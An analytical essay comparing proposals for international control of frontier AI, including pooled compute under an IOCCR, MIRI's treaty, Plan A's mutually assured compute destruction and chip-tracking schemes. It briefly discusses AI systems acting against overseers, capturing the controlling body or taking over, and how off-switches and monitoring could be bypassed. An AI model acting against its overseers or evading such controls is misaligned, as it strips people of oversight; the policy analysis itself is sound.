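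The author expects this competition to push people out of decision-making. As AI took over more work, human judgement would increasingly be the slowest step, and governments would be tempted to skip it. They would also depend less on their citizens. Modern states need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives the public some power over them. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their people less and tend to be less accountable to them, and the same might happen in a state that relies on AI revenue. Democracies would have to choose between keeping their safeguards and staying competitive.

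Rendall and colleagues similarly think a race would encourage states to delegate more military decisions to AI, possibly including nuclear launches. Several governments have given assurances that they will not do this, but the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system, intended to allow retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

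That supports only part of the diagnosis, because MSADS's argument concerns evenly matched states. Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence will last also weakens the military half of the diagnosis. If a nuclear-armed state can fall behind economically without becoming vulnerable to conquest, it can keep people in charge. The economic half is harder to rebut, since voters and companies may demand faster growth even when nobody threatens them. But many countries already accept slower growth in return for labour laws or environmental rules, so the pressure to automate everything may be weaker than the author expects.

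He also doubts that inspections alone could contain it. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, would inspect large data centres and training runs but learn little about what governments did with the finished models. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme that employed about 40,000 people, roughly ten times the Western estimate. Even when inspectors find a violation, enforcement can fail, as it did when Russia blocked action in the UN Security Council over Syria's chemical weapons. MSADS therefore combines continuous monitoring with enforcement powers that no single country can veto.

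### How the IOCCR would work

Members would first give the IOCCR authority over the supply of advanced chips. Its staff would track production, confirm that shipments reached approved facilities and monitor how much compute built up there. They would begin with existing large training centres and gradually merge them until one site or a very few held most of the world's frontier compute, including chips for inference as well as training. Major clusters could also have remote shutdown devices and pre-installed means of destruction.

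Outside these sites, members would ban AI research above a set amount of compute. The limit would have to fall as algorithms improved, so the IOCCR's monopoly would extend to smaller and smaller projects.

Inside, developers would work on advanced AI under the IOCCR's supervision. Without competitors to beat, they could spend more on safety and stop if they could not make a system safe. The IOCCR would use the best safe models to speed up work on defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and on military technologies that favour the defender. A sufficiently large minority of member states could also vote to pause development against the IOCCR's wishes.

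Members would run the models for approved purposes on the IOCCR's inference chips. The IOCCR would monitor every interaction between an AI system and the outside world to detect misuse and any system acting against its overseers. Monitoring would also ensure that all members learned about technologies developed with AI, so that none could gain a secret lead.

This would let the IOCCR see much of the world's business, medical and government work. Companies might hesitate to develop a new drug or material if their competitors' governments would learn how to make it. Patents offer one model, since an inventor publishes the details in return for a temporary monopoly, but MSADS would need similar rules for military and commercial secrets that nobody patents today.

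The amount of monitoring also conflicts with the rule that the IOCCR could use advanced AI only to develop and control safe systems, to accelerate defences, and for other specific tasks that members approved for a limited time. Human staff could not read every exchange with models that millions of people use, so the IOCCR would need AI to do it. The permission to use AI for "controlling" AI systems would then become a very broad exception.

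Members would share access to compute under quotas that change over time and depend on population and need. The author thinks a simple balance between the leading powers would be unfair to everyone else, and that populous countries would refuse to lock in a smaller share per person. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so a quota based on population alone would give it about 4 percent of the pooled compute. Taking need into account would presumably raise that share, but any formula that satisfied India would eliminate most of the United States' lead.

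As conditions stabilised, states would regain control of more inference compute and use it to run IOCCR models for approved and monitored purposes. The IOCCR's role would become mainly monitoring. MSADS makes this transfer depend on growing trust and better verification, so the parties could disagree indefinitely about when to make it. A cautious IOCCR could always find reasons to wait, and a state that got its chips back early would be harder to restrain afterwards.

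Governments are moving away from pooled compute. The Korea Times' *Who controls data controls the future* (2026) reports that Canada, France, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have introduced national compute funds and AI chip allocations in recent months. Worldwide spending on "sovereign AI" will reportedly pass $100 billion in 2026. The article warns that this trend could produce isolated national systems that cannot work together. The trend would also mean that more governments have their own chips to give up under MSADS.

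### Two layers of enforcement

If a member broke the rules, the IOCCR would first restrict that member's access to the most advanced models. For more serious violations it could cut off access to all advanced models, and for the most serious it could reduce access to general computing power. Harsher measures would need the support of more members.

These penalties work only on a country that depends on the IOCCR for compute. A state that seized chips on its own territory could ignore the penalties, so MS-MAIM gives states enforcement powers of their own. A minority of members acting together could disable compute remotely. The author suggests a threshold of about 30 percent as an illustration and says it could be higher, possibly above half. In an extreme case, one state could attack a facility without anyone else's approval. As under MAIM, the facilities would be far from cities.

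| Who acts | Action | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|
| IOCCR | Restrict the most advanced models | Smallest share of members |
| IOCCR | Cut access to all advanced models | Larger share |
| IOCCR | Reduce access to general compute | Broadest consensus |
| States together | Disable compute remotely | About 30 percent, as an illustration |
| One state | Attack a facility | None |

The actions in the table become steadily more severe, but the agreement they require rises and then drops. A group of states that failed to win broad support for cutting a country's compute could get a similar result by using the off-switch, so the consensus rule for the IOCCR's harshest penalty does not protect a country from a determined minority. The off-switch has a low threshold so that large countries cannot block action against a dangerous project.

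### What a 30 percent vote would do

The following figures are illustrative and not the author's. Suppose MS-MAIM has 20 members with one vote each, and a shutdown requires 30 percent of the votes. Any 6 members could then order one. To protect a dangerous project, its owner would need at least 15 members, possibly including itself, not to vote for a shutdown.

A low threshold also makes it easier to stop a harmless project by mistake. Suppose each state has a 0.1 probability of wrongly judging such a project dangerous and voting to stop it. If the states make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least 6 do so is the sum of C(20, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(20 − *k*) for every *k* from 6 to 20, or about 1 percent. Here C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* states out of 20. If a project really is dangerous and each state has a 0.5 probability of detecting the danger and voting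 to act, the same formula gives the chance of a shutdown, with 0.5 in place of both 0.1 and 0.9.

| Votes needed | States that must hold back to shield a project | Chance of a false shutdown | Chance of stopping a real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 32% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 15 | 1% | 98% |
| 11 | 10 | less than one in a million | 41% |

On these assumptions, 6 votes is a good compromise. Requiring a simple majority would almost never let a false accusation succeed, but it would miss a real danger more often than not. This is a problem for the author's suggestion that the threshold might go above half, at least if states find it hard to see what is going on.

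The 1 percent chance applies to a single vote. If members voted every month for ten years and judged each case independently, the chance of at least one false shutdown would be about 74 percent. The rules for restarting a site are therefore important. If a site stayed closed for as long as 6 states wanted it closed, that minority could block a harmless project indefinitely.

The weakest assumption is that states vote independently, because allies share intelligence and often vote with the same leader. If 6 of the 20 members always voted together, one mistaken report could produce all the votes needed for a shutdown. If the bloc and each of the other 14 states had the same 0.1 probability of error, the chance of a false shutdown would rise from 1 to 10 percent.

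Blocs can also protect a dangerous project. If 10 members were allied with its owner and never voted against it, at least 6 of the other 10 would have to detect the danger. The chance of that is 38 percent, compared with a 98 percent chance that at least 6 would detect it if all 20 judged independently. If all 20 relied on the same intelligence service, they would in effect have one vote. At any threshold, the chance of a false shutdown would then be 10 percent and the chance of catching a real danger 50 percent.

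Membership rules could decide who has the power to shut down computing facilities. If all 27 EU countries joined a 60-member body separately, they would have 45 percent of the votes, and 18 of them could shut down an American facility on their own. Washington would presumably insist on weighted votes or a single vote for the EU. But weighting votes by economic or military strength would bring back the great-power control that the low threshold for a shutdown is meant to prevent.

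The right to use force has no voting threshold, so no choice of voting rule would protect a site from a single government that attacked out of fear. Suppose five members could destroy a remote data centre, and each had a 1 percent chance per year of doing so by mistake. Over ten years, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. States might be far more careful than that with missiles, because the target's owner could retaliate.

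### Could someone capture the IOCCR?

Pooling so much compute would make the IOCCR worth capturing, whether by a powerful member, its own leaders or the AI systems it developed. The possible damage depends on how powerful AI becomes. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) begins with a range of possible outcomes once someone builds AGI. In one, bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up and governments cope. In another, AI that does not share human aims takes over. A captured IOCCR would be a serious nuisance in the first case, but if progress were rapid, its captor might face no competitor strong enough to resist.

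Other researchers accept some of this risk. Forethought's work-in-progress note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) also favours a short-term monopoly on AGI development, provided no single country controls it.

MSADS has several safeguards against capture. Member states would appoint the IOCCR's leaders for fixed terms, national authorities would watch its operations continuously, and a parliament could dismiss its executive. The IOCCR would not control the off-switch or the right to attack, so states could still act if every internal check failed.

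Those outside checks work best against an obvious seizure of power. A slow takeover, through appointments of allies and small extensions of emergency powers, might never give 6 states a clear reason to act together. The states would also rely on the IOCCR for much of their information about what its systems were doing, unless their own inspectors could examine the equipment and records directly. And a captured IOCCR could threaten to withdraw AI access from any country that seemed likely to vote against it.

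Using the off-switch also does more harm as countries come to depend on AI. If hospitals, banks and power companies ran on the IOCCR's models, shutting down its main site would hurt the states that ordered it. Members would hesitate to give that order, and the IOCCR's leaders would know this. Switches that could disable training chips while leaving everyday services running would help. Returning inference compute to member states would also help, although the IOCCR would then have less control over how they used it.

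### Off-switches as targets

An attacker who gained control of the off-switches could stop most of the world's frontier AI at once. Terrorists, criminals demanding a ransom, or a state about to start a war might have reason to try.

Engineers could give each of the 20 members a separate digital key and design the chips to obey a shutdown command only if at least 6 members had signed it. Someone who stole one key could not then shut down the chips. But if all the members bought the same equipment to store their keys, a single flaw in it could expose all 20. Voting blocs weaken the 6-vote rule in the same way, because both safeguards depend on the members being independent of each other.

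The design must also specify what the chips do when they receive no signal. If they run until a shutdown command arrives, a state running a forbidden project can try to block the command. If they stop unless members keep renewing their permission, blocking messages no longer protects the project, but anyone who cuts the site's communications can shut down its chips. Pre-installed means of destruction carry the greatest risk, because an attacker who triggered them would do permanent damage.

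Concentration also makes physical attack more attractive. Most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf could move elsewhere after the Iranian strikes. The IOCCR would have much less spare capacity, because most frontier compute would be in one or a few remote places. Air defences could reduce the risk, but strong ones would also obstruct the states that are supposed to be able to attack the site as a last resort.

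### Would a host state obey a shutdown?

Every IOCCR facility would stand on some country's territory and depend on that country for electricity, water, staff and protection from intruders. If other members ordered a shutdown that the host opposed, the host would have the nearest soldiers and could try to prevent it.

The Fable affair shows how quickly a host government can intervene. According to Tech Policy Press, the US order of 12 June 2026 cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. A similar order at an IOCCR site in the United States could send home every non-American engineer, including those most likely to report or resist a seizure.

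The host could disable an international facility without being hostile to the regime. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that the US government acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons, chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, and did not seriously consider the effect on allies. A future president could act in much the same way during a domestic emergency that had nothing to do with the other members.

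Washington cut off access in that case, whereas MS-MAIM needs a host to accept others cutting off its own compute. This is a harder test, because the host would be giving up something it wanted. A treaty could make the site legally inviolable, like an embassy, but the host's police would still have to enforce that status. MSADS therefore relies first on off-switches in the chips, and then on missiles.

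Off-switches would work against an unwilling host only if its engineers could not remove or bypass them with the chips in hand. Current hardware does not meet that standard. Missiles would be a believable threat against a small, lightly armed host, but much less so against the United States or China. Yet the IOCCR would start with existing training centres, and most of the first sites would be in the United States, which has far more compute than anyone else and is the country other members would find hardest to coerce.

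Moving the sites to a smaller country would make a shutdown easier to enforce, but the United States would have to send its most valuable chips abroad, where a powerful neighbour of the host might seize them. Splitting the compute between several rivals, so that each hosted something the others needed, would give every host a reason to comply. It would also mean more sites to monitor and less pooling of compute than MSADS aims for.

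### The Coal and Steel Community and the Baruch Plan

The author models the IOCCR on the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC), which placed the coal and steel industries of six countries under a common authority soon after the Second World War. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed it on 9 May 1950. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty on 18 April 1951, and the institutions were operating by August 1952, 27 months after the proposal. The author thinks states could act even faster if they believed AI threatened their survival.

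The ECSC's executive, the High Authority, could make binding decisions without every government's agreement. A Council of Ministers had to approve some of the most important ones, and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss the High Authority. The ministers used their power in 1959, when they refused to let the High Authority declare a crisis and limit production during a coal glut. Under MSADS, governments would need that sort of power over the IOCCR. But the refusal also shows how national interests can stop a supranational body from acting in an emergency.

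Conditions for the ECSC were unusually favourable in 1950. Only six countries joined, all of them under American military protection, and the United States supported the project. West Germany had a strong reason to join, because the Allies already restricted its heavy industry and the ECSC offered it equal treatment. Companies kept their mines and steelworks, and no government had to hand over a technology that it expected to decide the global balance of power.

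The United States had proposed something closer to the IOCCR in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

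The two sides disagreed about who should give up what first. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would dispose of its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had none, would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its own programme while the Americans were still armed. It proposed instead that states ban and destroy nuclear weapons before setting up the controls, and it would not give up the veto. On 30 December 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not go into effect without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

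The failure of the Baruch Plan is evidence that even a grave threat may not bring quick agreement. The delegates met less than a year after Hiroshima was destroyed, and fear of the new weapon made each side less willing to take the first risk. MSADS would reverse the roles. European countries without a lead in AI would propose it, and the United States would have to give up its advantage early, while rivals with fewer chips would give up less.

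Members could reduce that risk by handing over their compute in stages, with inspectors confirming each round before the next began. No country would then have to trust the others with everything at once. But this would take longer, and the most powerful AI projects would remain under national control until the transfer was well advanced.

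## How do other plans divide control among states?

The Baruch Plan failed largely because neither superpower would take the first risk. Four recent proposals handle that problem differently. Two start with the United States and China, one with middle powers, and one with the countries that sell advanced chips. The choice of founders matters because they would write the rules, and countries that joined later would mostly have to accept those rules or stay out.

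### A treaty to halt progress

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely. They think learning how could take decades.

The United States and China would join first and form the Executive Council, which would act only by consensus (Article III). They could admit other members or invite governments to their debates, but a country outside the council would have no vote on the rules. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, and either founder could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues start with these two countries because a halt by one would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six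 months. If both paused without making others do the same, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The main limits are in Articles II, IV and V. An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²² FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it in writing |
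| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Holding a cluster of chips | Above the power of 16 H100s | The owner must keep it in a declared, monitored facility |

The limits on chips help enforce the limits on training. On fairly optimistic assumptions, sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore train a model that requires approval without getting it, but would struggle to train a banned one.

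Governments would have 120 days to find and declare the larger clusters. Big data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre (Article VI) and check what the chips were doing (Article VII). Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

The ban on new models would start below the computing power used to train the frontier models of 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, based on a judgement from August 2025 that these could not do much to speed up AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can automate such research, governments must also control inference, which is harder to monitor. The draft therefore becomes less adequate with each more capable model finished before it takes effect.

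Limits on training would also fail if research continued as usual. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen chips could then train a model in a week that the treaty was meant to prevent.

Articles VIII and IX would therefore restrict research into more capable general models, cheaper training, training across scattered computers, and better AI chips. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep the limits meaningful. They think governments could monitor the people involved, because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. Officials would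 interview researchers, track where they worked, place auditors in some organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures would be least effective against a few people pursuing a new approach on ordinary computers.

### Who could enforce the treaty?

Article II presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This avoids much of MAIM's trouble with red lines, because an accuser would need to prove only the size of the training run, not its developers' intent.

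If a government suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in (Article X). Members would normally respond to a confirmed violation first with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, Article XII would let any member sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its facilities. The council would review the attack afterwards, and all members would promise in advance not to retaliate if the attack was measured.

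The consensus rule would let the United States or China block a challenge inspection of its own territory, because every council member must consent. Either could presumably also block a finding that its own attack on another country was unjustified. Smaller countries would have neither protection.

The two founders would rely mainly on their own intelligence services and the right to attack to keep each other in check. The technical body would pass everything it learned to those services. This is close to MAIM, though with far more information. The promise not to retaliate is the least believable part, since an American president would be unlikely to accept a Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas just because a predecessor had signed Article XII.

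Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, a country could leave with twelve months' notice (Article XV). During that year it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable, and it could still face attack afterwards. A government that wanted to leave to race for more advanced AI would have a strong incentive not to comply. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, including switches that let each founder shut off the other's chips, but do not require them. Their agreement lets the council cap yearly chip production, which would limit how much new hardware a country could have when it left.

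They concede that the political will for all this does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* suggests proceeding in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then open secure channels and notify each other of major training runs. They would sign binding limits only after jointly testing inspection methods.

### Would it need every country?

A country outside the treaty could keep racing, attract researchers who had lost their jobs, or host secret laboratories for members. In a separate essay, MIRI argues that such a country would lack the chips. If the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, no outsider could realistically make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Members would refuse to sell the country any chips, and they would monitor the chips it rented from them remotely. The chips it already had would wear out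 or become obsolete.

Countries would also have reasons to join. Members could use the coalition's computers for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Outsiders would face bans on selling AI services to members. A researcher who moved abroad to do prohibited work would risk arrest.

This is a reasonable answer to worries about small holdouts, but it does not help if the United States or China refuses to join. MIRI also considers the participation of other countries with large stocks of chips vital. Holdouts could eventually make up for a shortage of chips with better algorithms, though MIRI expects that to take a country with little compute many years.

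### Plan A and mutually assured compute destruction

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, which describes another deal between the United States and China, called Plan A. In this year-by-year scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains the arrangement in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down nearly all the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side could audit. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training models there. Both governments would cap the models' capabilities and raise the cap together. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it, at about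 the level of the most brilliant humans. They would then spend years using those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the aims people intend.

Frontier companies would have to publish their model designs and training methods, although data centres serving customers would stay private. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, gives several reasons for this openness: outside researchers could help with safety, dangerous practices would come to light, and inspectors could enforce the deal more easily. A consortium would decide which published algorithms were too dangerous to use.

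MIRI's draft would make it illegal to publish much of the same research. In the online discussion of the plan, one reader urged the AI Futures Project to restrict the exchange of ideas, since someone might publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The group replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, though it was open to tougher rules if governments wanted them. Another participant pointed out that secrecy is also dangerous, because if only Washington and Beijing knew of such a method, each could use it without the other finding out.

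Under Plan A, other countries would be observers with almost no vote. In return for following the rules, they would get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls this a "nice gesture" that is not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. That judgement is blunt, given that chip factories need machines from the Netherlands.

The plan moves ahead within a couple of decades because its supporters doubt that a deal could last much longer. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the nuclear treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which soon broke down. A long pause would also give cheaters time to make progress with hidden chips, and better technology would eventually let a small laboratory train a dangerous model.

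To discourage cheating, the plan relies on mutually assured compute destruction. Each side would build its new data centres where the other could destroy them. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. Each side's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the other. If either side caught the other cheating, it could withhold the messages and destroy the data centres. Each country would keep as much compute as it held before the deal in "cold storage", beyond the reach of this threat. This is meant to return both to roughly their original balance of hardware if the deal breaks down.

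### The dry-tinder objection

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, compares Plan A to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. Plan A's deal would hold back dangerous software while the world built far more computers. If the deal collapsed, an intelligence explosion could happen much faster than it would have without one.

The plan's estimates imply that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If compute grows by a factor *R*, the speed-up is 5 raised to the power log₁₀ *R*, or 25 times for a hundredfold increase and 625 times for a ten-thousandfold one. The table applies this to an explosion that would otherwise take a year. The last column instead assumes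 that each tenfold increase only doubles the speed.

| Deal collapses in | Compute relative to 2030 | Duration at fivefold per tenfold | Duration at twofold per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 3 months |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 23 days |

The exact speed-up is very uncertain, but even the milder assumption would leave other governments little time to respond. Published algorithms would add to the danger, because anyone who cheated could immediately use everything the consortium had banned. By then, many more companies and countries would also have enough compute to try.

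*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* notes that the plan's creators answer this worry partly with mutually assured compute destruction. If both sides could reliably destroy the extra hardware, it would not speed up a later race, but they would have to destroy nearly all of it. If compute had grown ten-thousandfold and they destroyed 99 percent, the remainder would still be a hundred times the 2030 stock, enough for an intelligence explosion 25 times faster.

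Forethought doubts that either government could detect cheating quickly enough, because a few days' delay might be too long. A cheating government could also copy its models elsewhere before the bombing, disable the off-switches in advance, or send troops to defend the sites. Davidson suggests keeping each country's forces well away from its own data centres, and building safeguards into AI systems worldwide so that nobody could use them to look for weaknesses in the inspections.

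He worries most that the victim would choose not to retaliate. If the United States cheated, China would leave American data centres alone under the logic of nuclear deterrence, because attacking them would mean losing its own. Retaliation could even weaken China's position. Under the plan's figures for 2040, China would have roughly half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much once both had only the compute they kept in cold storage.

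The destruction would also have to include chip factories and robots, or the cheating state could soon rebuild. By the late 2030s, that might mean destroying most of the physical economy. A government would accept such losses only if it was convinced that a fast intelligence explosion would be worse, and a later president might not be. Davidson considers handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems that would bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would make retaliation more certain, but it resembles the Soviet Dead Hand system, and a single false alarm could ruin both economies.

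A third power makes the arrangement still harder. If Europe reached the frontier, it might put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Neither country could then destroy all of Europe's compute alone, so the United States would have to trust China to destroy the rest. Under MSADS, a group of members could avoid this problem by disabling everything at once, but only if the off-switches worked.

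Building more compute has advantages. Forethought accepts that adding hardware is probably a safer way to make AI more capable than developing new algorithms. With more hardware, developers could use very large models that reason in readable text, while without it they might use smaller models whose reasoning people cannot follow. A large, monitored stock of chips also makes a hidden stock less useful. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would give its owner little advantage if many others were running AI legally, but it might be decisive if everyone else had dismantled their chips.

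Davidson nevertheless leans towards freezing hardware first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later, but they would be very reluctant to demolish thousands of data centres they had already built. A serious weakness of his approach is that algorithms leak more easily than chips. A reader commenting on the Forethought essay added that American and Chinese officials would have trouble agreeing on which research was safe, while computing hardware is relatively easy to govern.

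The choice also depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Speeding up an uncontrolled intelligence explosion adds little risk if it is already almost certain to kill everyone, but Plan A could cause the explosion it is meant to avert if shortages of compute would otherwise have prevented one. The AI Futures Project does not claim to have settled the matter and says that a much longer halt, which it calls Plan S, might be better.

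### Starting with middle powers

MIRI's treaty and Plan A both leave most countries waiting for the United States and China to act. A proposed agreement among middle powers would let those powers act first. The proposal calls the likely alternative the "Vassal's Wager", in which a country that cannot compete in AI allies itself with a superpower and hopes the superpower will still respect its sovereignty after gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The ally is also betting that the superpower can keep its AI under control, which the ally can do little or nothing to influence.

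Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and limit imports of AI services from them. They would set red lines for AI research in advance and attach a penalty to each. As a country crossed more of them, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. All members would act together, so that a superpower could not easily single one out for retaliation. In extreme cases, they would treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence, which would require a very broad reading of international law.

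These duties would begin only once the members accounted for at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. The double condition keeps a few small countries from provoking a superpower. Europe could not activate the agreement by itself, because the EU produces roughly a sixth of the world's output and has only about a twentieth of its people. Adding India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people, would probably barely meet both conditions.

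The designers hope membership would then spread. As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying out would grow, until each superpower could badly hurt the other by joining. Both would eventually accept inspections like those in Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft. A coalition without the superpowers would have to rewrite parts of those articles before using them, because Article IV requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve each sizeable training run.

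The early members would suffer large losses. If the United States stayed out, European companies could lose access to American AI services. After the alarm over Fable, governments would be choosing similar losses for themselves. They might accept that in return for real influence over American policy, but a superpower that thought it was close to superintelligence might put up with any sanctions for a year or two. The designers acknowledge that more extreme measures would probably then be necessary. The plan is therefore much more plausible as an early move than as a response to a crisis.

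If too few countries signed the agreement, its duties would never take effect and nobody would lose much. But if it took effect and failed to sway the superpowers, its members would have damaged their economies and might still end up making the Vassal's Wager, with a patron that was angrier than before.

### Chips in exchange for oversight

In July 2025 Haydn Belfield, a researcher in AI governance, proposed four institutions that rely more on access to chips than on threats. National regulators would supervise AI projects above set levels of compute. An international agency modelled on the IAEA would harmonise and monitor the regulators' work. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. The fourth institution would be a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies trained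 frontier models.

The Secure Chips Agreement is based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives countries access to civilian nuclear technology in return for promising not to build bombs and accepting inspections. It could start with the United States and the allies whose companies make chips and chipmaking equipment. These countries already restrict sales to China, and the agreement would replace a list of forbidden customers with conditions that any customer could try to meet.

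If a country broke its promises, suppliers would stop selling it chips, but the penalty would take effect slowly because the country would keep the chips it had. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip usually lasts only a few years, so the threat would be serious for a country that planned to stay near the frontier, but much less so for one that only wanted to finish a single training run.

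Refusing to sell chips works best against countries that have to buy them. China is building its own supply chain, and certification becomes less useful as China learns to make more of its own chips. The United States would be on the supplying side, so other members could restrain it only if the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would withhold their equipment and components from American companies. An American-led project to build frontier AI would also make the agreement look to Beijing like a way of keeping rivals behind. Belfield's design is the easiest to start because it requires the least of Washington, but it also does the least to stop Washington from racing.

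### Where the plans disagree

| Plan | Who joins first | What they restrict | Who can stop a violator | If the deal fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSADS | France, the UK and the EU start the process; the US and China must follow | Frontier AI outside shared sites | The IOCCR, a minority of members, or one state by force | States disable or attack the pooled compute |
| MIRI's treaty | US and China | Large training runs, unmonitored clusters and AI research | The council through sanctions; any member by force | A leaver must give up its chips or risk attack |
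| Plan A | US and China | The pace of progress and the use of dangerous algorithms | The rival, with switches or bombs | Each side destroys the other's new compute |
| Middle-power agreement | Countries with 20 percent of world output and population | Trade in AI with outsiders; dangerous research | Members together through sanctions; force in extreme cases | Members bear the costs while the superpowers continue |
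| Secure Chips Agreement | The US and allied chip suppliers | Chip sales to countries without certified regulation | Suppliers, by ending sales | Buyers keep the chips they have |

Only MSADS would put most frontier compute under one operator. The other plans leave it with companies or national governments and add inspectors. Pooling compute makes it harder for a country to use its own chips in secret, but a captured central body would do more damage. National ownership spreads that risk but gives the strongest owners more freedom. If leaders in Washington and Beijing both decided to resume the race, no other country would have a say under Plan A. Under MIRI's treaty, another member could claim the right to attack, but the two violators would control the council that judged the attack. Under MSADS, the remaining members could still order a shutdown, unless the hosts had disabled the switches.

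The dispute over whether to pause AI or manage its progress is partly about how long agreements last. If a deal had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years but only a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty. This favours Plan A's shorter schedule. But a collapse would do less harm under MIRI's treaty, because the council could have limited the growth in chips and members would have held back algorithmic progress. MSADS falls between the two, since its members could either develop AI or pause it at the shared sites.

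If the superpowers agreed to start, most of the world's compute would come under control at once. Middle powers could begin without them but would have to bring them in later, because no coalition can inspect American or Chinese data centres from outside. The order would still affect the final terms. Under Article VI of MIRI's draft, for example, the whole council would have to approve each sale of chipmaking equipment between members. If European governments joined a treaty that the United States and China had already written, ASML might need Beijing's permission to ship a machine to Taiwan.

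## Can states find the chips and check what they are used for?

The plans for controlling AI all need inspectors who can locate AI chips, and most also need a way to tell what they are being used for. Governments could probably track new chips from the factory with ordinary records and inspections, if the chip-making countries agreed. Chips already sold are harder to find, partly because smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of them. Checking what a chip computes without exposing its owner's secrets is harder still, and much of the equipment for it does not yet exist.

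### Following a new chip

Nvidia designs AI chips and sends the designs to a manufacturer, usually TSMC, which prints dozens of processors on a silicon wafer and cuts them apart. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. A packaging plant joins each processor to its memory. Testers check the result, and companies such as Supermicro build it into servers for data centres.

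Inspectors could count chips at any of these stages, but packaging looks like the best one. A count of wafers gives only a rough total, because some of the processors on every wafer are defective. At the packaging plant, each good processor becomes a finished chip with a fixed number of memory stacks, so inspectors can compare the plant's records with those of the memory makers. If each chip needs eight stacks and the plants received 8 million, they can make at most 1 million chips. If they declare only 900,000, inspectors would need to account for the other 800,000 stacks, which could be in storage, scrapped or in 100,000 undeclared chips.

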